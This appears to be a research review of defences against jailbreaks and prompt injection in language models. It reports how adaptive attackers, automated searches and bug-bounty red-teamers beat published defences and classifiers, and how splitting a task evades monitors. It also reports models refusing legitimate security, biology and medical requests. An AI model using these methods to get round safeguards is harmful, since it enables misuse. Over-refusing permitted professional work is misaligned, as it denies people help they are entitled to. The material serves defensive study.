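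If this reading is right, a patch that teaches a classifier to recognise a new disguise won't reach far beyond that disguise, while a patch that strengthens refusal or improves detection of harmful answers should reach further. The defence described earlier, built from the parts of published attacks, falls between the two because it can recognise familiar parts in new combinations but not new parts.

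According to *Steering Beyond the Support*, existing steering defences rely on a fixed set of known jailbreaks and fail on attacks unlike them. The paper proposes training against simulated activations of a jailbroken model, which researchers can produce without knowing any jailbreak strategy. This is attractive because it tries to cover what successful attacks do to the model instead of how attackers write them.

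Jailbreaks also often transfer from one model to another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* finds, across 20 open models and 33 attacks, that transfer is more likely when the two models represent harmless prompts in similar ways and when the attack is strong on the first model. An attack seen by one developer is therefore probably useful training data for others, and sharing attacks is a fairly easy way to help more developers with each report. The finding doesn't show that different attacks on the same model work alike.

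### Looking for the effect of a jailbreak

Whatever happens inside the model, every universal jailbreak has to produce harmful answers to many different requests. Piet and colleagues use this to look for attacks that their weekly retraining would miss:

1. Check whether the model's answer to a prompt was harmful, and continue only if it was.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
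3. Put ten known harmful requests, each of a different kind, into that text one at a time, and give the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, treat the text as a jailbreak.

The last step distinguishes a jailbreak from a prompt that happened to get one bad answer. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it found attacks with computer-generated endings, which looked nothing like the training data and which the retrained detector missed. It makes too many mistakes for the developer to retrain on its results automatically, so Piet and colleagues suggest passing the results to human analysts.

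The method works only after the model has given at least one harmful answer, and only if the first check flags that answer as harmful. For that check, the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for content such as violence and self-harm. The method also can't find a jailbreak written for a single request, because swapping in other requests would break it. Piet and colleagues left such jailbreaks out of their study because they take more effort to make and can't be reused. That is a good reason to expect them to be rare, but they could still be harmful.

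## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

The experiments with patches mostly used fixed lists of attacks, so they don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against attackers who adjusted to each one, to measure how much difference adaptation makes.

### Twelve defences, retested

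Three of the defences use prompting, such as adding instructions that tell the model which text to trust. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, meaning separate detectors like the input classifiers described earlier. The other two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as whether a model can still repeat a secret word when suspicious text follows it.

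In every attack, the attacker proposed some text, ran it against the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write the next ones. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and had up to 800 tries at each scenario. In another, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defence. They also tried a method that uses the target model's internal calculations, and held an online competition that offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted over 500 people.

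Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the table, "success" means the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked. For the defences marked †, Nasr and colleagues ran both the fixed and the adaptive attacks themselves, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard test in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker plants text in the data it reads. The other figures for fixed attacks come from the designers, and a dash marks a missing figure.

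| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting† | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching† | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | near zero | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI† | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard† | Filter | 26% | 94% |
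| Model Armor† | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard† | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON† | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | near zero | every case tested |

These figures depend on the protected model as well as the defence. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios and adapted ones in 100%, so Spotlighting made almost no difference to either. Every fixed attack against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini failed without any defence, but adapted attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with those fixed attacks would see a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

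Spotlighting cut the success of adapted attacks on GPT-5 Mini to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The Spotlighting result doesn't fit that conclusion, though they expect that an attacker with a larger budget would get through. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% to 39%.

People broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people may have tried each one, and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked, but the rate was about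 the same without the defence.

### Why fixed tests misled the designers

Nasr and colleagues blame overfitting. Designers build examples of attacks into a defence and rely on it to generalise to new ones, but the public collections of attacks are small, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those examples. Defences that stopped nearly every attack in public tests were often among the easiest to break.

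This explanation applies to StruQ, MetaSecAlign and the filters, which learnt from known attacks. It doesn't cover Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON, which involve no training on attacks and did about as badly. Their designers may have overfitted them by trying several designs and publishing the one that scored best on a fixed list of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the same twelve defences on a small model from Alibaba and likewise concluded that fixed tests overestimate robustness.

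Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the automated search that was completely new to the research literature or the internet, so variants of known attacks were enough to succeed. This makes the earlier results on patches less reassuring. Peng and colleagues found that a patch cut the success of variants 15-fold, but they had chosen those variants in advance.

### The precedent in image recognition

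Research on image classifiers had already run into this problem. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Standard attacks calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Attackers could get round these defences because the errors were still there and could be found in other ways.

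In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen more image defences, whose designers had tried to run adaptive tests. Tramèr and his colleagues argued that good attack tools already existed but the designers had not used them well. Tramèr later worked on the retest of the twelve language-model defences.

One approach lasted. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on adversarial examples that they generated afresh throughout training, against the classifier as it stood at that moment. Let *θ* be the classifier's settings, *x* an image, and *d* a change to the image. Training on changes *d₀* that somebody computed in advance means choosing *θ* to minimise

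average over images of loss(*θ*, *x* + *d₀*)

Madry and colleagues instead minimised

average over images of [the largest loss(*θ*, *x* + *d*) for any *d* no bigger than *ε*]

In the first case, the classifier can reduce its loss by learning to handle only *d₀*. In the second, once the classifier can handle one change, the search inside the training loop looks for another that still causes errors. Madry and colleagues searched by following the gradient in repeated small steps, and argued that a classifier that resists this attack should resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

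The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the method mainly protects against the types of attacker used in training. The protection also depends on the limit *ε*. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with *ε* = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining with a larger *ε* failed to extend this protection. That is unsurprising, since a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel the same grey.

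Text has no obvious equivalent of the limit *ε*, because someone can reword a request completely and keep its meaning. Searching for attacks on text is also slow. Nasr and colleagues point out that a standard gradient attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a 20-token ending. Data Sentinel's designers trained it against a worst-case attacker, much as Madry and colleagues had done, but attacks in the retest still got past it every time.

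### Fresh attacks in the training of language models

OpenAI has since applied the idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other. The researchers include Chuan Guo, who helped design MetaSecAlign, and Nasr.

In the training on AI agents, the attacker could edit one piece of data that the defender would read, such as a search result, and could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earned a reward if a valid attack succeeded, and the defender earned one if it resisted and finished its original task. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. The training took roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a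 production model.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, showed that the usual robustness tests missed a great deal. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, yet earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red.

The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and settings they had excluded from training, including all those involving coding agents. It resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection, in which the attack is in the user's own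 message.

This is somewhat better than the history of image recognition would suggest, because much of the protection carried over to unfamiliar settings. But GPT-Red helped to train GPT-5.6 and also ran the test that produced the 4% result, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The test left out OpenAI's other protections, which would make attacks harder in practice. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is still far from solved.

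A Google DeepMind experiment shows how much such results depend on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for ways to make a model take an action unrelated to its task. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
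|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Someone who tested Argon only with the weaker attacker would have concluded that it was secure. A fixed test would also have been misleading, since fewer than 1% of the attacks that Google replayed from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. As in OpenAI's test, the researchers switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures overstate the risk to a complete product.

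Attackers can also learn from experience. Kurakin and colleagues gave their agents a list of strategies that had worked before. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in about 65% of scenarios within 150 tries with a fixed list, whether or not it was empty. It succeeded in 95% when it started with an empty list and added to it after each success.

### Replies, and defences that have held

The designers of the twelve defences don't seem to have published a direct rebuttal. Two of them took part in the retest: Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who published Prompt Sandwiching. A later version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeed at most 2.2% of the time on three more models, and it adds a gradient-based attack. These tests don't rebut the retest's result, because Nasr and colleagues got their 96% with the automated search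 and consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

Some papers on newer defences make narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026) claims protection only against fixed prompt injections. It also tests an adaptive attack, but against most combinations of model and defence the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper declines to count this as evidence of robustness. That seems right after the experience with hidden gradients, since an attack can stall either because the defence is strong or because the attacker's way of measuring progress has stopped working.

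*WARD* (2026) offers some support for training guards against an attacker that adapts. Its guard for web-browsing agents became more robust with each cycle of this training, while existing guards failed more often as the attacker made more attempts.

The other promising results come from defences that don't rely on a model to recognise attacks. One of them, Progent, checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent was no more successful, at 2.6%. They used only one handwritten attack template and call the result a single small data point.

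*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. The exception was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against such systems. They add that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

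These methods would be hard to use against jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the user's request shows what the agent is supposed to do, so a rule can block everything else. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so there is no trusted request to enforce. A program also can't search an answer for every possible explanation of how to make a weapon, as it can for a known password.

### How far the results apply to misuse

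Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. They did as badly as the rest, but two cases are limited evidence, and Kurakin and colleagues describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as fundamentally different problems.

Misuse may be easier to detect than prompt injection in one respect, because an output classifier can still check the model's answer to a jailbreak. An injected instruction can look like ordinary office business, so a filter that blocked it would also block a lot of harmless text. At least three of the four filters in the retest were small models trained on known attacks. They had little in common with the large output classifiers that Anthropic uses, so their failure is only weak evidence about those classifiers.

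The automated attackers also had more information than most users would. Those attacking the filters saw each detector's confidence score, and those attacking RPO and Circuit Breakers used the probability that the model assigned to particular words, which a chatbot does not normally display. But the results for MELON suggest that such information helps but is not essential. On a model from Meta, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. The people in the competition did not know which defences they faced, if any, and still beat every challenge.

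A bigger gap in the evidence is how much effort it takes to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, which is standard practice in security research. However, the economic argument for safeguards depends on the effort an attack requires. Their data give a partial answer. When the search succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries. With a defence in place, the median was between 14 and 46. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort required, but most of the defences seem to have increased it only slightly.

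No attacker in the retest risked losing an account, which matters because success often takes many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker planting instructions for a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others.) A developer who suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could keep many attackers near the lower end of this range.

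An attacker could avoid suspension by practising on an open-source model and using only the finished attack on the real target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) notes from a recent competition that attacks don't carry over easily between open-source and frontier models, which makes this approach less useful. An attacker could also get round a ban by using stolen accounts.

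The retest also set an easier goal than some kinds of misuse require, because the automated search only had to find a text that worked in one scenario. Someone who needs dozens of answers would have to find a universal jailbreak or search again for each answer. The high success rates in the retest don't show that universal jailbreaks are easy to find, but they are more worrying for misuse where a single answer is enough.

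Few of the people developers catch put this much effort into getting past safeguards. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, though skilled ones can beat them. But automation may reduce the skill required. Their search used a commercial model and a design based on open-source software. In the Google DeepMind tests, attackers built on the freely available models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke through Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries. This rate is low, but the most successful attackers were built on the most capable model, and free models are improving too.

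## Expert misuse that resembles legitimate work

The attackers in those tests had to find wording that a safeguard would misjudge, but a skilled person may not need to. Someone who already knows how to break into a network or handle a dangerous virus can ask, plainly and one at a time, the same narrow technical questions that security staff and virologists ask every day.

If an attacker and a researcher send the same sentence, a detector that reads only that sentence can at best estimate what share of the people who send it mean harm. Even unlimited training data wouldn't remove this limit, so strictly speaking it isn't overfitting, but overfitting makes the problem worse. A detector trained on blatant abuse may learn to treat an attacker's vocabulary as the sign of an attack. If it does, it will block professionals who use those words and let through an expert who avoids them.

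### Professionals who sound like attackers

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from student teams defending live computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague answers to 12.2% of the requests, although every request had a legitimate purpose. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. The rate was highest for two of the most important jobs, securing systems against attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%).

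Campbell and colleagues could predict the models' refusals little better than chance from attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation (AUC 0.57), but using a numerical summary of each request's meaning gave an AUC of 0.83. This suggests that the models refused requests that were close in meaning to an attack, as much defensive work is, rather than simply matching keywords.

The models refused more often when users said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. Judging by these rates, only about 140 requests included the claim, and those may have involved more sensitive tasks. But when the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself probably played a part. LayerX got Claude to attack a network by claiming authorisation, so it is reasonable for a model to give little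 weight to a claim it can't check. The overlap between misuse and legitimate work also matters in the dispute over ordinary code-repair requests to Claude Fable 5.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology when it tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. Frontier models missed many concealed threats, yet they refused routine research often enough to be a real problem. Refusal rates varied widely between companies, which suggests that developers disagree about how much useful research to give up for safety.

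### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it will catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 110 false alarms for each true one. Moving the threshold changes the balance, as these invented figures show:

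| Threshold | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |

At the middle threshold, the detector is 900 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a harmless one. But there are 99,999 harmless requests for each malicious one, so the detector raises about 111 false alarms for each true one (99,999 divided by 900). To get one false alarm per true one while still catching 90% of malicious requests, it could flag only about one harmless request in 110,000. This is much harder when an expert writes like a researcher, because malicious requests then look more like harmless ones and the ratio of 900 falls towards one.

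Developers can pass flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check. Suppose the first check raises 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones. If the second removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, 100 false alarms and 81 true ones remain, which is a manageable number. This works only if the second check can detect something that the first one missed. A more accurate check of the same text won't help if the text is what a legitimate researcher would have written.

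The false alarms are also spread unevenly across users. If researchers and security staff send 1% of all requests and receive all the false alarms, an overall false positive rate of 0.1% means the safeguard blocks a tenth of their harmless requests.

Claude Fable 5 may be an example of this. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and exam questions in anatomy and physiology. Its refusal rates were well above Anthropic's reported average of under 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, so it could easily be low even if people in medicine face many more refusals. The paper could not establish whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals.

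### Harmful tasks divided into harmless requests

Attackers can also divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a frontier model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that was more willing to help. On one task, writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Dividing the task but giving every part to the same model didn't help, so the gain came from combining the two models. Claude did only the harmless part, so training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably wouldn't have stopped this.

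Those models are long out of date, and another language model judged whether the code worked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested newer models on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because weak models got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly. When the researchers split each question into parts and had a weak model combine the answers, accuracy rose to 45–51%. The best jailbreak they tried reached 19%.

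Dividing tasks was less of an advantage against models that refused less, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro several jailbreaks did better. This suggests that as developers get better at blocking jailbreaks, attackers will have more reason to divide their tasks. The scores somewhat overstate the danger, because anyone can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, and choosing the right answer is much easier than carrying out a biological project.

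*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that when harmful agent tasks were split into parts, guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and agents refused the parts far less often than the whole tasks. The labels were arguably correct, because the researchers had designed each part to be harmless on its own.

### Monitors that read several requests together

Monitors that read a whole conversation do much better on divided tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports AUCs of about 0.95 for the best of these monitors, which caught around 95% of divided tasks at a false positive rate of up to 10%.

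These monitors did not always work on another kind of attack. One that judged the intent of the conversation scored 0.96 on divided tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection, which is hardly better than guessing. A version that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection. A monitor can therefore overfit to a kind of threat as well as to a technique, but here a fairly small change in what it judged fixed the problem.

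Flagging attacks at the right time was harder. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the step that completed the attack. Monitors that judged actions produced well-timed flags in only 33% to 50% of divided tasks. Most of the other flags came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work, which in real use is when an attacker is hardest to tell from a professional.

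The main collection of divided tasks also contained about as many harmful conversations as harmless ones, but Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is much rarer in the real world. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a false positive rate of 10% would produce more than 10,000 false alarms for each true one.

Attackers can also spread a task over several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) points out that monitors confined to one conversation lack the long-term view that security teams rely on to catch slow attacks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 when it judged each part separately, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. But attackers could cause many more false positives by mixing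 in harmless requests.

To catch attackers who use several accounts, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from any account.
3. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest.

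The researchers hid cyberattacks in a stream of harmless conversations, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
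| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Reading across accounts helps, and it noticeably delays only about 1% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them in different accounts. This supports learning from past attacks, even when the examples are only minutes old.

But detection fell as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic may contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at that ratio, the monitor wrongly refused about 400 harmless conversations in a stream with 272 harmful ones. The harmless traffic also came mostly from coding and web-browsing agents, so the test shows that the monitor can distinguish attackers from programmers but leaves open whether it can distinguish them from security testers.

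All of this assumes that an attacker's requests have enough in common for the monitor to connect them. *TwinGate* (2026) describes another monitor that looks across requests, and reports that it outperformed three rivals, one of which wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including a version of TwinGate, against attackers whose accounts the service could not link. The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on kinds of task the defences had not seen. The paper concludes that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as a reliable way to link accounts to people, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

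### Rules, reviews and verified access

The same problem affects written policies. A rule against writing ransomware covers people who ask for ransomware, but an expert may only need help with an encryption routine that backup software also uses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two requests can call for identical actions, and proposes judging the action instead of the stated purpose. The criteria are how much the action would contribute to an attack, how much harm it could do, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. Under such a policy, an expert attacker who asks for something that defenders often need will get it. Writing the rule this way is honest, because a classifier can't reliably tell the attacker from a defender anyway.

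*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological information into three groups: information most relevant to a catastrophe, biomedical research that people could misuse, and related biology. A developer could then refuse requests for the first group more strictly than requests for the others. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) adds that tests of such safeguards should count both the risk the safeguards reduce and the legitimate access they take away. More precise rules should reduce needless refusals, but an expert can still ask for parts of a dangerous project that look harmless.

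A developer can learn more from an account's history than from any single request. A question about one flaw in one product reveals little about the user's intent, but if the user asks about the same flaw in thirty organisations' systems, the developer has reason to ask why. Even a full history may be consistent with both authorised penetration testing and criminal hacking.

Verified access adds information that isn't in the text. The developer checks who someone is and where they work, and gives approved professionals answers that it refuses to others. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million requests in the earlier example concern sensitive techniques, and that these include all 100 malicious ones. If 90% of the honest requests on these topics come from verified professionals, the developer can answer those and refuse everyone else. This would stop all 100 malicious requests and refuse 9,990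 honest ones. The detector in that example refused about as many honest requests but stopped only 90 malicious ones. The developer would also need a classifier that recognises sensitive topics, which is much easier to build than one that recognises intent.

These numbers are invented and don't account for attackers who would get verified or use stolen access keys. The virologists in Anthropic's September 2026 cases might well have passed a check of their qualifications. Verification for sensitive topics also does little to stop attackers who divide a task into parts, since the parts may not look sensitive. A developer would have to link ordinary accounts to real people too, which would reduce users' privacy and shut out some who can't prove who they are, with students and independent researchers losing the most.

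Campbell and colleagues tested only users' own claims of authorisation, so the bad results for those claims are a reason to give the model reliable information about users' status, not evidence against verification. None of these studies tested a working verification scheme, so the case for verified access still rests mostly on arguments like the one above.

### How much experts gain from the help

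The main counterargument is that experts need the help least. A virologist already knows most of what a model could explain and may find the rest in a textbook. If so, safeguards that stop beginners may prevent most of the harm that models would otherwise add, even if experts get past them easily. Jones and colleagues accept a version of this point, since an attacker who could produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from a model.

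Their results only partly support it. The weak models in their experiment can stand in for attackers of different ability. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 13B's success rate rose from 0% to 4%, Llama 2 70B's from about 3% to 43%, and Mistral 7B's from 24% to 50%. Mistral 7B, the most capable without help, gained less than Llama 2 70B, but Llama 2 13B gained almost nothing, probably because it couldn't use the help. If people are similar, the greatest danger may come from those with some training, who can also ask questions that sound professional.

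A later experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also found large gains for attackers with limited ability. A freely available model solved none of a set of difficult hacking challenges alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed more capable agents that each saw only part of the task. Neither experiment gave a model to human experts, so neither measures how much an expert gains from using one.

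Relative gains can also mislead. In another invented example, a model raises a beginner's chance of causing a disaster from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The beginner's chance is now ten times as high and the expert's only one and a half times, but the expert's rose by 5 percentage points and the beginner's by 0.09. It would take about 56 beginners to add as much risk as one expert. There may well be more than 56 beginners for each expert, so the example doesn't settle which group matters more, but it shows that a small relative gain can be serious.

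The idea that experts gain little from AI is also more convincing for knowledge than for labour. Language models can now find thousands of severe software flaws, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, who cite work by Anthropic and OpenAI. A skilled hacker knows how to look for such flaws but doesn't have time to look everywhere, so a model that does the searching could help that hacker more than a beginner who wouldn't know how to use the results. Serious projects also need several kinds of expertise. The engineers in Yemen presumably knew something about rockets but lacked programmers.

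## Red-team tests of safeguards on deployed models

Most detectors in published tests are small models that protect little of value. Companies with the most capable models use larger systems and pay people to try to break them. Anthropic has published more than any other developer about how its system, Constitutional Classifiers, works and how it has failed. The system is a useful test of the overfitting argument because its training starts from a description of harm instead of a log of attacks.

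### Training from a written description

Anthropic calls the description a constitution. It is a list, in ordinary English, of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted half includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted half includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into classifiers in five steps:

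1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak and combining these changes. This is called augmentation.
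4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several messages.
5. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this, together with harmless text from contractors.

This makes the classifiers less dependent on past misuse, because the developer can add a kind of harm to the list before anyone has attempted it. But the third and fourth steps use known jailbreaks, so while the classifiers learn what counts as harm from the description, they learn about disguises largely from past attacks. The disguises matter, since detection generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of augmentation.

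The output classifier has an extra difficulty, because it must decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is complete. Let *y* be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that *y* is 1. Training minimises

Σₜ error(*y*, *pₜ*)

plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. Early in training, *pₜ* is the classifier's score at token *t*. It then gradually becomes the highest score so far, which is what matters in use because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, since the classifier would learn from only one token at a time.

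### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

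In the best reports, red-teamers mostly used two methods. Some reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent. Others got the model to write such a long answer that it earned points for length, and Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers even when the request is openly harmful. So the classifiers seem to have handled already known attacks well. The rewording is more worrying, because an expert who asks innocent-sounding questions does much the same thing.

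The researchers argue that partial success is of little use to someone who needs help with a long project. In a simplified version of their argument, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, as the most successful participant did. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all *N* steps is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. Sharma and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration. It also fits a beginner better than an expert, who may need help with only one step and would still have a 60% chance of getting it.

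### Two attacks that got through

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later bounty on a practical version of the same design, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic, compared with about 44% for the prototype. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. The paper uses this term for an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. (Anthropic elsewhere mentions only one universal jailbreak from a bounty on the first generation, so the count probably depends on the version and the campaign.)

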